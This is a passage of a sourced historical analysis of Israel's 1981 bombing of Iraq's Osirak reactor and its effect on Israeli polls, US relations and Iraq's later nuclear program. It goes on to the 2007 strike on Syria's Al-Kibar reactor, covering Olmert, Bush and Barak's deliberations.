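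Voters could feel the results before June. Inflation fell from an annual rate of 143 percent in the second half of 1980 to 94 percent in the first half of 1981, according to the Bank of Israel's *The Economy*, and sped up again after the election. Israelis spent 25 percent more on consumer goods in the first half of 1981 than a year earlier, according to official figures in JTA's *Israel's Living Standards Soar* (1981).

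Likud's biggest jump in the polls followed these measures, from 20 seats in February to 33 in March. The Christian Science Monitor's *Israeli coalition, improving in polls, slashes sales tax* attributes the rise in part to Aridor's program. Labor stayed at 45 that month, while a new list under Moshe Dayan, the former defense minister, fell from 19 seats to nine. Many of the returning Likud voters had therefore probably been considering Dayan's list.

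Begin's popularity rose again in May, when Syria had anti-aircraft missiles in Lebanon and he was threatening to destroy them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Crisis in Lebanon gives boost to Begin popularity* (1981) put the two parties level at 43 seats. By the end of the month, a Jerusalem Post survey had Likud ahead, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Begin's party comes from behind in poll*.

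JTA's *Latest Poll Shows Likud Well Ahead of Labor Party* (1981) offers the most direct comparison, between a poll from just before the raid and one from just after. The Christian Science Monitor's *Israeli poll shows gain for Begin after A-raid* (1981) gives Likud's peak, and JTA's *Labor Has Slight Lead on Election Eve* covers the last week of the campaign. The table's figures are seats in the 120-member Knesset.

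| Date in 1981 | Likud | Labor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20 | 58 | JTA |
| February | 20 | 45 | JTA |
| March | 33 | 45 | JTA |
| About 20 May | 43 | 43 | The Christian Science Monitor |
| End of May | 45 | 42 | The Christian Science Monitor |
| Just before the raid | 42 | 43 | JTA |
| Just after the raid | 46–47 | 40 | JTA |
| About 21 June | 49 | not given | The Christian Science Monitor |
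| About 22 June | 45 | 39 | JTA |
| 29 June | 40 | 43 | JTA |
| Result, 30 June | 48 | 47 | Israel Democracy Institute |

JTA's two polls imply that Likud gained four or five seats. The Jerusalem Post's surveys imply a gain of four, from 45 at the end of May to 49 three weeks later. The gain was equivalent to a little under 4 percent of the vote and lasted roughly two weeks. In the final week of the campaign, the Dahaf institute's pollsters found Likud going from a six-seat lead to a three-seat deficit.

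Very little of the gain shows in the result. Likud finished one seat ahead, while the last polls before the raid had ranged from one seat behind to three ahead. Both big parties did better than those polls had suggested, taking a record 95 seats between them, because smaller lists collapsed. So the raid probably won Likud a couple of seats at most, and perhaps none.

A couple of seats would have mattered, though, because Begin's new coalition had 61 seats, the smallest possible majority. Likud beat Labor by 10,405 votes, and a seat that year took about 15,000 votes. The raid may have given Begin his majority, but nobody can show that it did.

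The raid's effect on the vote is hard to isolate. Polls taken before the raid differ from one another by almost as much as Likud's supposed gain, and more than 20 percent of voters were still undecided a week before the election. Other events in the three weeks between the raid and the vote complicate the picture further. About two weeks before the vote, while pollsters were recording the effect of the raid, the government announced an unusually low inflation figure for May. Likud supporters were also breaking up Labor rallies, and observers attributed Labor's late recovery to disgust at the violence. *Israeli Election Study, 1981* (Arian, 2006) was the survey best placed to separate these effects, but its interviewers finished the last round on 6 June, the day before the raid.

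People who approved of the raid did not necessarily vote for Begin. Six of the pilots had Labor stickers on their family cars when they greeted him at their base, according to Bernard Avishai's account of the election in The New York Review of Books. Avishai thought the raid, Aridor's subsidies and Begin's tough talk about Syria had all helped bring poor Jewish voters of North African origin back to Likud. These voters also had a long-standing grievance against the Labor establishment.

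### What it cost Israel

At home, the raid hurt the opposition more than the government. On the Monday Begin said in a radio interview that Peres had advised against the attack. Peres replied that he had objected only to the date, and Begin then sent Peres's top-secret letter to the Knesset's Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee and released its text. Peres called this further proof that Begin was putting the election first and, according to Time, accused the government of bending "national affairs to suit party aims". But he now had to defend having tried to stop a raid that succeeded. Yitzhak Rabin, his rival in the Labor Party, praised the mission. Gur complained that he had to "walk on hot coals" to criticize the government while foreigners were attacking it, and he defended Israel's use of American aircraft. The release of Peres's letter gave later opposition leaders a good reason not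 to put their doubts about a planned strike in writing.

Foreign governments almost universally condemned the raid, but Israel's punishment was light. On 19 June the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted 15 to 0 for Resolution 487. The resolution condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter, recognized Iraq's claim to compensation and called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to international inspectors. But the council imposed no sanctions, and Israel did not admit inspectors to its reactor at Dimona. In September the International Atomic Energy Agency suspended technical aid to Israel.

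The Reagan administration's main penalty was to hold back four F-16s, and officials disagreed about even that. In *Israeli Raid on Iraqi Nuclear Facility*, a memorandum to the national security adviser, Feith (1981) argued against rebuking Israel without rebuking Iraq just as emphatically. On 16 June Reagan said that Israel "might have sincerely believed it was a defensive move" and that he had not decided whether it had broken American law, according to JTA's *Reagan Concedes Israel Had Reason for Concern over Iraqi Nuclear Plant*. He also suggested that Washington would have welcomed a chance to intervene with the French (transcript in Jewish Virtual Library's *News Conferences & Interviews on the Middle East/Israel* (1981)). Washington had already tried that and failed, as his secretary of state had told Begin in April.

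Washington extended the suspension after Israel bombed Beirut in July, and Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced its end in mid-August, after about ten weeks (Texas Jewish Post (1981)). In December, after another quarrel over Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights, Begin complained to Lewis that the United States had "punished" Israel three times in six months, the first time over the raid (JTA's *Text of Begin's Statement* (1981)). In June, though, he had found American anger useful in the campaign. After hearing a false report that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted to end all military aid, he asked a campaign crowd whether Weinberger had heard of the Jewish children murdered in the gas chambers.

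The consequences were much milder than the ministers who opposed the raid had predicted. Anwar Sadat, whom Begin had embarrassed by meeting him three days before the raid, called it intolerable but kept the peace treaty, and the Arab League passed a resolution. In 1991, after American forces had fought Iraq, US defense secretary Dick Cheney gave David Ivry, who had commanded the Israeli air force in 1981, a satellite photograph of the wrecked reactor with a handwritten note of thanks. The raid gave later prime ministers considering a strike a precedent in which a few months of American displeasure were eventually followed by gratitude. But Iraq was already at war with Iran when Israel attacked, and it did not retaliate.

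## Whether Iraq's reactor served a weapons program and what bombing it achieved

Cheney's thanks to Ivry rested on the common belief that without the raid, American troops would have faced a nuclear-armed Iraq in 1991. The political scientist Dan Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, argues that the raid gained little or no time. The dispute depends on how much plutonium Osirak could have made, whether Saddam wanted it for a bomb, and what his scientists did after the reactor was destroyed. These are separate questions, since Saddam could have badly wanted a bomb and still bought a reactor poorly suited to making one.

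### How much plutonium Osirak could make

A reactor's heat output limits how much plutonium it can make. Fissioning about one gram of uranium-235 releases one megawatt-day of heat. Each fission frees two or three neutrons. One has to cause the next fission, and the fuel, coolant and structure absorb some of the others. That leaves at most about one neutron per fission to convert an atom of uranium-238 into plutonium. As a rule of thumb, a reactor that runs on natural uranium therefore makes about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day.

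France sold Osirak as a 70-megawatt reactor, but Reiter notes that a heavy-water attachment would have limited it to 40 megawatts. Running at that power for 300 days a year, it would have generated 12,000 megawatt-days of energy and about 12 kilograms of plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb, so in theory Osirak could have produced enough plutonium for three bombs every two years.

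With its ordinary fuel, Osirak could not have come close to the plutonium output given by the rule of thumb, which assumes natural uranium, nearly all of it uranium-238. Osirak's highly enriched fuel held very little uranium-238 to capture neutrons, and the ordinary water around the core absorbed more neutrons than graphite or heavy water would have. In *Safeguards and Tamuz* (1981), Gruemm, who ran the IAEA's inspections department, calls the plutonium that would have built up in the fuel negligible. To make more, Iraqi operators would have had to put natural or depleted uranium in the neutrons' path. The most productive method was to place 15 to 20 uranium elements among the fuel and surround the core with a blanket of more uranium. Even then, some neutrons would have escaped or been absorbed by the water.

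The estimates in the table come mostly from Reiter. The CIA's two figures are from *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), an assessment written two years after the raid, and the IAEA's figure comes from Gruemm. The last estimate is Jeremy Tamsett's, who defended the raid in a 2004 article.

| Estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, uranium in vacant core positions only | 1 kg | 8 years |
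| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
| French | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israeli | 8 kg | 1 year |
| CIA, with a blanket | up to 10 kg | about 10 months |
| IAEA, best possible arrangement | 8 to 16 kg | 6 to 12 months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | about 4 months |

Tamsett's figure is roughly what the rule of thumb gives for a reactor running at 70 megawatts every day of the year, which is hard to believe of any research reactor, especially this one. The IAEA's upper figure would also require running at more than 40 megawatts. The Israeli estimate is two-thirds of the 12-kilogram ceiling, so it is physically possible, though probably only with a blanket. Much of the disagreement is about that blanket. The CIA's estimate rises tenfold if Iraq built one, which the agency doubted it could do in secret.

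### Whether anyone would have noticed

Osirak's core sat in an open pool, so anyone standing over it could see how it was arranged. Gruemm argues that a uranium blanket would have been obvious and might have needed conspicuous extra cooling equipment. It would also have used up fuel unusually fast. The CIA estimated a demand of about six core loads instead of the usual three or four, and France supplied all the fuel. Under the contract, French technicians could stay at the site until 1989, and they filed daily reports. The IAEA planned to inspect every two weeks once France delivered more fuel, and later to install cameras. According to Reiter, diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the pool about 1,200 times.

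Gruemm was defending his own department, but the CIA had no such stake and "strongly" believed that Iraq would find it very difficult to build a blanket without the IAEA or the French detecting it.

Critics of the inspections made some good points. *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector* (1981) complains that Soviet and Hungarian nationals had carried out every inspection in Iraq since 1976, and that inspectors had to give notice. The Israeli strategist Shai Feldman, in *The Bombing of Osiraq Revisited* (1982), pointed out that Iraq had kept inspectors away for months in late 1980, after the Iranian air raid. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed through that period and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. Still, Gruemm's confidence rested partly on planned inspections whose details the agency had not settled when Israel bombed the reactor.

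A harder question is what anyone would have done if inspectors had caught Iraq cheating. Gruemm quotes the Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman, who thought the inspections perfectly reasonable as long as a country respected them, but noted that a country could leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. Gruemm largely concedes this, writing that the main deterrent is the punishment a cheat expects. France could have stopped the reactor by cutting off its fuel, but Iraq would have kept whatever material it already had.

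Later events suggest that this worry was sound, at least about the fuel. According to Gruemm, France delivered about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1980 and nothing after that. This was half the amount the IAEA considered enough for a bomb, and far less than the 30 kilograms that Begin's ambassador had reported that autumn. Israel's bombs missed the fuel, and in November 1981 inspectors found all 39 assemblies. After Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990, his scientists began a crash program to make a single bomb from the French uranium and other reactor fuel, which they would enrich further. Some UN inspectors later thought the scientists might have succeeded by mid-1991. Reiter considers that much too early, because they hadn't built the centrifuges or finished a design. Even so, Iraq had set out to make a bomb from safeguarded fuel, as Israelis had said it would, and it had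 waited until a crisis in which it no longer cared about being caught.

### What Saddam wanted

Saddam wanted nuclear weapons before 1981, according to *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (Brands and Palkki 2011). The paper draws on high-level records of his government that became available after the American invasion in 2003. *The Israel Factor and the Iraqi Nuclear Program* (Brands 2011) describes a private meeting of senior Baath Party officials on 27 March 1979. Saddam spoke of drowning the enemy in "rivers of blood" and told the officials that Iraq would obtain a bomb from "our Soviet friends", use it to cancel out Israel's nuclear threats, and then fight a long conventional war for the land that Arab states had lost in 1967.

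Saddam made these remarks to his own party rather than a foreign audience, so they are better evidence than anything Begin could quote in 1981. They describe a war of attrition under nuclear cover, not the sudden nuclear attack Begin feared, though few Israelis would have found that reassuring. The remarks show what Saddam wanted a weapon for, but we can learn very little about Osirak from them because he expected to get this bomb from Moscow.

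The evidence tying the reactor to a bomb is weaker. Reiter quotes Saddam saying in September 1975 that the purchase was "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon", but his source is Nakdimon's book, which drew on Begin's circle. Reiter's claim that Saddam ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon in defiance of the treaty comes from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist who later defected. Other insiders have attacked Hamza's reliability, including Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, himself a defector, who called him a "professional liar". Another Iraqi scientist, Imad Khadduri, says that the weapons program began only after the Israeli raid, which Reiter thinks is probably an overstatement. All the scientists had reputations to protect, and a weapons program is easier to defend as a response to Israeli bombing than as a plan for conquest.

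Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) used several new Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists from the program, according to USC Dornsife. She found that Iraq's pursuit of a weapon before the raid was "both directionless and disorganized" and that Saddam had not secured a budget or an organization for it (quoted in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*). In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief, she adds that Iraq intended Osirak to teach its engineers skills they would need if they ever acquired a better reactor outside the reach of inspectors, not to produce plutonium for weapons.

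This explanation fits the 1970s well, since Osirak was Iraq's second choice after a reactor better suited to making plutonium. It also suggests that the old dispute over whether the reactor was "peaceful" was badly framed, because Osirak could have brought Iraq closer to a bomb without ever making the material for one. Begin was right that Saddam wanted a bomb, but he probably overestimated how much the reactor had helped him get closer to one.

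Neither Feldman, writing in 1982, nor the CIA had access to the Iraqi records. In June 1983 the CIA still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq, although one had been running for almost two years.

### What Iraq did after the raid

In 1979 Saddam jailed Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, on suspicion of helping the opposition. He brought Jafar back in September 1981 and, according to Jafar's memoir, told him that Iraq could not keep the Israelis at bay "without something to deter them with". Jafar was to build a weapon in secret. The next month Saddam discussed with his advisers why he wanted one, as the Wilson Center's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Senior Advisors Following the Israeli Attack* (1981) records.

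The program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, according to figures Reiter takes from Hamza and Jafar. Even if they exaggerate, the growth was very large. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty because leaving would have exposed the program. Inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work continued elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to scatter their factories and hide the heat they gave off.

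Braut-Hegghammer concludes that the raid set off a covert weapons program that had not existed before, but forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. France declined to rebuild the reactor, although Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay. In 1985 Iraq began planning a secret plutonium reactor, to be built partly with equipment salvaged from Osirak, but it dropped the plan three years later after only paper studies. The scientists had to rely on enriching uranium instead. In August 1990 they had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more, and plans for a thousand. Jafar expected the thousand centrifuges to be ready in 1993 or 1994, with enough uranium for one bomb. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and for three a year from 1997.

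The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis (2005) suggests in *Osirak Revisited* that the bombing did not leave Israel better off. He says the choice was between a plutonium reactor under inspection and a hidden enrichment program, and he would rather have had the reactor. Braut-Hegghammer's point that enrichment was the slower route does not refute him, because a slow program that nobody is watching can be more dangerous than a faster one that inspectors visit every two weeks.

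### Whether the delay was enough, or lucky

Defenders of the raid answer that Saddam did not have a bomb when he needed one. Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council member, wrote that the raid merely set Iraq back, but by just enough that it never acquired a weapon. Amos Yadlin, one of the pilots in 1981 and later head of Military Intelligence, claimed that the Iraqi program was "never fully resumed" (quoted in The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*). Pollack's argument is much better, because the program came back many times larger.

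Pollack's argument works only if Iraq would have had a bomb by 1991 with Osirak intact, and Reiter gives good reasons to doubt that. By 1991 Iraqi scientists still hadn't mastered the shaped explosives that compress a bomb's core, the device that supplies the first neutrons, or a design small enough for a missile. A plutonium bomb would have raised much the same problems. The few hundred scientists of the old program would have had to solve them in nine years to have a bomb by 1990, when thousands working later with far more money had not solved them.

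The end of Iraq's weapons program also owed a great deal to luck that Israel's leaders could not have planned on in June 1981. Saddam invaded Kuwait three or four years before Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb, which led to a war he lost and inspections he could not refuse. The bombing in that war would not have ended the program by itself. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that American pilots missed many of their targets and left some sites alone because the United States did not know they existed.

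Luck is not a complete answer to Pollack, though, because delaying a program allows more time for something to end it. If there were a 10 percent chance each year that a coup, a lost war or a change of policy would end the program, five extra years would give a 41 percent chance of that happening. But this supports the raid only if the raid delayed the program, and Reiter thinks it may have sped it up.

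A better argument for the raid comes from the crash program of 1990. If Osirak had been running for most of the 1980s, Saddam would have entered the Kuwait crisis with years' worth of French fuel to seize, and French technicians would have had no right to be on the site after 1989. He might have needed only a few weeks to collect enough uranium for a bomb, although building one would have taken longer. The argument depends on what fuel France would have sent. Around the end of 1981 the French decided that a rebuilt reactor would get only Caramel, which was useless for bombs. Reiter thinks they might have decided this even without the raid, because Mitterrand was in power and Caramel was by then on the market. In that case, Saddam would have had little worth seizing even if Israel had never bombed the reactor. If the raid did change their minds, it did more good by changing French policy than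 by destroying the reactor. The evidence doesn't settle whether France would have chosen Caramel without the raid.

### Other attacks on nuclear programs

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. Most took place during wars, and their record is poor. British commandos failed to destroy a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942, and the plant lost a few months of production when the Allies dropped hundreds of bombs on it the next year. From 1984, Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr, mostly as another economic target.

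Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, found that some attacks did hinder the target country, and that Israel's two peacetime raids, on Iraq and later on Syria, had unusual advantages. Each country had its program in one place that Israel knew about. Both also depended on foreign suppliers, who could be scared off. Fuhrmann and Kreps cite France, which refused to help Iraq after 1981. They judged that Iran was less vulnerable in each of these ways.

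Two successes by one air force are a weak basis for generalizing, especially since Israel presumably chose targets it expected to be able to destroy. The cases where nobody attacked are just as hard to draw conclusions from. John F. Kennedy's administration considered bombing China's nuclear plants, and India came close to bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, but neither attacked, and China and Pakistan both got the bomb. Fear of a wider war was one reason the United States did not attack China, so China's getting the bomb does not show that an attack would have been worth it.

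Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the nuclear program is. A country at an early stage may decide that starting again is too expensive. One that is partway to making its own fissile material may either give up or speed up, and one that has mastered the whole process may build a bomb faster. This is her hypothesis, and it is unclear where Iraq fits. By her account, Iraq had barely begun, yet Saddam reacted more like a ruler with an advanced program to defend. If she is right about early programs, attacks are most effective when the legal case for them is weakest.

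Scott Silverstone, a political scientist at West Point, uses the term "preventive war paradox" to describe how an attack can succeed as a military operation but leave the attacker less secure in the long run. Other governments come to see the attacker as a threat and become reluctant to cooperate with it, and the target has a stronger reason to want a deterrent. Sullivan, explaining the idea for the Modern War Institute shortly before the June 2025 war, calls the 1981 raid an operational success and a strategic failure.

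Israel's raid only partly fits Silverstone's argument. Saddam did respond with a secret nuclear program, as Silverstone would expect, but the diplomatic damage was slight and mostly over within months. The raid may well have made an Iraqi bomb more likely, which is a serious charge against it, but Israel never faced one, so "failure" is a strong word.

No one can know how many years the raid gained or lost, because no one can observe what Iraq would have done with the reactor standing. The case does show that destroying the key building does not always end a determined ruler's effort, since Iraq went on to build a larger second program, and that a bombed country does not always end up with a nuclear weapon, since Iraq had none in 1991. The Iraqi sources are fairly good evidence of how Saddam came to start the secret program, because he gave Jafar the Israeli attack as his reason. They can't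 show that he would otherwise have gone without one. He had wanted a bomb since at least 1979, and he was fighting Iran. Reiter himself allows that even effective inspections at Osirak might eventually have driven Iraq to a hidden program, and claims only that the raid probably brought it on sooner.

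## The 2007 strike on Syria's reactor and the decade of official silence

Israel missed Syria's reactor for about six years, but once Mossad had photographs of the inside, nobody in the Israeli government seriously doubted its purpose. Osirak's location, by contrast, was common knowledge, and the argument was about what Iraq wanted the reactor for.

### Three dozen photographs

Syria began building the Al-Kibar reactor around 2001, in a desert canyon near the Euphrates, with North Korean help. American intelligence agencies had been watching North Korean nuclear officials visit Syria, and by 2005 they had traced the contacts to the Deir ez-Zor region. They found a large building there in satellite pictures but could not tell what it was, because Syria had hidden the reactor hall behind thin outer walls and a false roof. Unnamed officials explained this to reporters in a *Background Briefing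 with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008).

Israel looked harder for secret nuclear weapons programs after 2003, when Libya gave up one that Israeli intelligence had failed to detect. According to *Outside the Box* (Melman, 2018), Military Intelligence went back through its files and found that Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani engineer who had supplied Libya, had also visited Syria. *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor* (Wertman, 2022), which draws on interviews with most of the main participants, reports that analysts spotted the building in the summer of 2006 and by 1 November thought it was probably nuclear. Meir Dagan, the head of Mossad, disagreed because he didn't believe Syria had the skill to build a reactor, let alone keep one secret.

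In early March 2007, Mossad agents in Vienna copied files from the computer of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, who was there for an IAEA meeting. Melman writes that they broke into his hotel room, while Makovsky (2012) writes in *The Silent Strike* that they broke into his home in the city. The files included about three dozen color photographs taken inside the reactor building.

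Begin had no evidence in 1981 comparable to these photographs. They showed a steel-lined concrete reactor vessel, with vertical tubes for fuel and control rods laid out much as in North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon. The Syrian reactor was a gas-cooled graphite reactor, the type Iraq had first asked France for, and only North Korea had built one in the previous 35 years. No power lines led out of the building, and Syria already had better facilities for research. American analysts also matched the windows, doors and ducts in the photographs to their satellite pictures, so the photographs were very unlikely to have been taken at another site.

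Mossad and Military Intelligence have since fought over who deserves credit for discovering the reactor and who was to blame for discovering it so late. Gross (2018), in *Ex-Mossad chief*, reports that Tamir Pardo, a later head of Mossad, called the delay a "resounding intelligence failure" and said that a team of Mossad agents had corrected it by pure luck. Gabi Ashkenazi, the military chief of staff in 2007, backed Pardo, telling Melman that none of the reports he had received seriously linked Syria with nuclear work. According to Fishman, in *SAO*, a top-secret state comptroller's report from 2007 also found serious flaws in the services' work and called the reactor a "strategic surprise".

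Amos Yadlin, who led Military Intelligence at the time, accepts the comptroller's phrase but rejects the blame. Yadlin and Siman-Tov (2018) argue in *The Attack on the Nuclear Reactor in Syria* that it would have been a failure only if Israel had found the reactor after it started running. That standard would count even a discovery one week before startup as a success. Yadlin's case against Mossad is stronger, since his analysts suspected a reactor while Dagan was dismissing the idea, but they couldn't prove it and Mossad did. Each service claims credit for its part in the discovery and blames the other for the years that passed before it.

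### Olmert asks Bush to bomb it

Ehud Olmert, the prime minister who received the photographs, was in no position to ask the public to trust him with another war. He had taken office in early 2006 and that summer had fought Hezbollah in Lebanon for 34 days, in a war that many Israelis considered a failure. On 30 April 2007 the Winograd Commission, a government-appointed inquiry, faulted him in an interim report for making military decisions hastily. *Red Light, Green Light*, Doran's review of Yaakov Katz's book *Shadow Strike*, gives Olmert's approval rating afterward as 3 percent. But Hoffman, in *Olmert's rise in polls worries Likud, Labor*, describes a 3 percent figure from that spring as the share of Israelis who wanted him reelected, which is a tougher test than approval.

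Olmert decided almost at once that Israel could not tolerate the reactor, but he wanted the United States to destroy it. He thought Syria would be less likely to retaliate against the Americans and Iran would take the warning more seriously. Most of the General Staff, including Yadlin, thought Israel should do it alone. In April Olmert sent Dagan to Washington with the photographs before telling his Security Cabinet. He told Wertman that the cabinet's dozen or more ministers were more likely to leak than the few Americans who would know.

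The CIA took the photographs seriously but was wary after its mistakes over Iraq's weapons in 2003. Its director, Michael Hayden, told President George W. Bush in June that he had high confidence that Al-Kibar was a reactor and that North Korea had built it. He also believed it was part of a weapons program, but with only "low confidence", because nobody had found a plant to separate plutonium or a team designing a warhead.

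Olmert tried to answer this at the White House on 19 June. According to *Book excerpt*, a passage from Katz's *Shadow Strike*, he reminded Bush that the United States had dropped its own atomic bombs from planes. If 35 Syrian aircraft took off together and two of them carried bombs, he said, Israel might not stop both. His argument addressed the missing missile warhead but not the missing separation plant, without which Syria could not have used the plutonium. Five years later no one had found such a plant, although Syria had not allowed anyone to look for it.

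Vice President Dick Cheney was the only senior official who wanted an American strike. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, and Robert Gates, the secretary of defense, feared a regional war, and Rice had lost faith in the Israeli army after the 2006 Lebanon war. The journalist Bob Woodward later argued that Cheney had failed to learn from earlier intelligence failures. Abrams, Cohen and Edelman, who had all taken part in the discussions as officials, called Woodward's account revisionist and misleading in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* (2011).

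On 13 July Bush telephoned Olmert and proposed diplomacy, though accounts of the plan vary. According to Elliott Abrams, then a deputy national security adviser, in *Bombing the Syrian Reactor* (2013), Rice proposed telling the IAEA, demanding inspections, and going to the UN Security Council if Syria refused. In Makovsky's version, an envoy would give the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, an ultimatum to dismantle the reactor under the supervision of the council's five permanent members. Under either plan, Assad would have learned that the reactor had been discovered. Abrams wondered what would stop him from putting a kindergarten next to it, and Olmert expected him to stall until it was running.

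Olmert told Bush that he was disappointed and that Israel would act. Bush replied that the United States would not get in his way, and ordered his officials to keep quiet. Gates was furious and complained that Israel was holding America hostage. An Israeli general told Makovsky that Olmert had not asked for a green light but took the lack of a red one from Bush as approval. Abrams, who had wanted Israel to carry out the strike, told Keinon that Bush "chose the wrong option" in preferring diplomacy (*Abrams*).

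Unlike Begin, Olmert told the Americans everything at the start, even though one leak could have ruined the operation. In return, Bush, who now knew Olmert's reasons, promised not to obstruct him, despite thinking an attack was the wrong choice.

### Barak and the Winograd report

By then Olmert was also fighting his defense minister. Ehud Barak, a former prime minister and chief of staff, won the leadership of the Labor Party in June 2007 and replaced Amir Peretz at the ministry within days. He agreed that Israel had to destroy the reactor but didn't think the army was ready to do it.

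Barak (2022), in *When Israel Struck Syria's Reactor*, writes that he found two plans, both flawed. The first was a massive air attack, nicknamed "Fat Shkedi" after the air force commander, Eliezer Shkedi. It would certainly destroy the reactor but might start a war with Syria and Hezbollah. The second would attract little notice but might leave the reactor standing. About a week later, Shkedi sketched a smaller air raid on a napkin, and Yadlin proposed another quiet option. Barak ordered preparations for both. He also asked the United States for munitions and spare parts, and in August an American ship unloaded 35,000 tons of them at Ashdod.

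The delay frightened Olmert and most of the service chiefs because they faced the same deadline that had worried Begin's ministers, the reactor's startup. Israel's atomic energy experts estimated that bombing the reactor once it was running, or "hot", would contaminate the Euphrates and endanger millions of people. Barak answered that a careful attack soon after startup would not do this. He had a point, because a reactor's most dangerous waste builds up as it runs, but to his colleagues he seemed prepared to miss the deadline.

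The worst confrontation came in the Security Cabinet on 1 August. When a general began to read out the army's recommendation to attack as soon as possible, Barak ordered him to stop. Olmert took the general's notes and read them to the ministers himself. Barak defends his order by saying that officers may disagree with their minister but may not bring the cabinet a recommendation he has never seen. He let Yadlin speak because the head of Military Intelligence reports directly to the government on national assessments.

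Olmert came to suspect that Barak was waiting for the Winograd Commission's final report, due around the end of the year, in the hope that it would force Olmert out and let Barak order the strike himself and take the credit. Yadlin believed this too, though Shkedi found it hard to imagine that a man with Barak's record had such a motive. A mid-June poll explains why the suspicion spread. It showed Olmert's party, Kadima, falling from 29 seats to 11 and Barak's party, Labor, rising from 19 to 29. In 1981, the question had been whether Begin timed the strike on Iraq's reactor to help him win an election. No election was due in 2007, so suspicions about political timing centered on the Winograd inquiry.

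Barak calls the charge "complete nonsense". He told Somfalvi in *Barak's version* that he used to open every meeting by declaring that Israel must destroy the reactor, because he expected people to misrepresent him. Part of his answer is self-serving, but the dates mostly support him. By his account, he ordered the army on 3 August to have both quiet plans ready by 1 September, and he voted for the attack on 5 September. The Winograd Commission (2008) did not deliver its final report to Olmert and Barak, both still in office, until the following 30 January. Waiting for it would have meant delaying the strike until months after the reactor was expected to start.

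Olmert's urgency was also reasonable. American analysts later judged that Syria had finished the outside work in early August and could have started the reactor at any time, although weeks or months of testing were likely. Barak was relying on Israel's spies to warn him when time was running out, and they had only just found the reactor. His gamble succeeded, and Israel carried out the smaller raid instead of the one that might have started a war.

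### The vote of 5 September

Olmert had told the generals on 31 August that the Security Cabinet would meet on 5 September. The air force flew its last rehearsal on the night of the 4th, dropping live bombs, according to Mosaic's *The Inside Story of Israel's Destruction of a Syrian Nuclear Reactor* (2019). The same day, the Israeli embassy in Washington reported that an American journalist had been asking about a reactor in Syria. Melman relays a rumor that Dagan had arranged the tip to push the ministers into acting. Even if he did, the tip can't have caused the meeting, which Olmert had already planned.

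At the meeting, Ashkenazi told the ministers that the attack had to take place that night, before the story got out. He and Yadlin both thought war was unlikely. The ministers approved a resolution to which Olmert and Barak had added a handwritten warning that the attack might lead to war. They left the method and the hour to Olmert, Barak and the foreign minister, Tzipi Livni. Barak writes that this was meant to prevent leaks, and that the attorney general had confirmed beforehand that the ministers could delegate the decision.

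Avi Dichter, the minister for internal security and a former head of Shin Bet, was the only member of the Security Cabinet who didn't vote in favor. He abstained because he wanted the full cabinet to make the final decision on how and when to attack. Begin's ministers had also let others decide the timing, but they did so seven months before the raid on Iraq's reactor. The 2007 ministers voted only a few hours before the strike, so Dichter was objecting to giving up much less control than Begin's ministers had.

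Olmert, Barak and Livni stayed behind and chose Shkedi's smaller raid for that night. Shortly before midnight, four F-15s and four F-16s took off. They flew north over the Mediterranean and then east along the Syrian-Turkish border while electronic jamming blinded Syria's air defenses. The pilots had orders not to shoot down Syrian aircraft unless the aircraft interfered. They dropped 17 tons of explosives on the reactor, which did not yet hold any fuel, before one in the morning. Makovsky puts the number of workers killed at between ten and about three dozen.

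Olmert telephoned Bush and told him, in guarded language, that something in the north no longer existed. Bush replied that all of America would be behind Olmert if Syria responded.

### Leaving Assad room to deny it

Iraq in 1981 was at war with Iran, shared no border with Israel and had no ballistic missiles that could reach it. Syria in 2007 had both a border with Israel and missiles that could reach it, and its leaders had seen the Israeli army perform badly in Lebanon a year earlier. So the planners tried to make it easy for Assad not to retaliate.

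They thought Assad would have two reasons to hide a successful attack. He had broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty by building the reactor in secret, and he would not want Syrians to know that he had failed to protect it. Psychologists who had studied him for years advised the army that he might not retaliate if Israel did not corner him by publicly claiming the attack. Yadlin and Siman-Tov call this his "room for denial". A small raid in a remote place would leave few witnesses, and if Israel then said nothing, Assad could choose what to tell his people.

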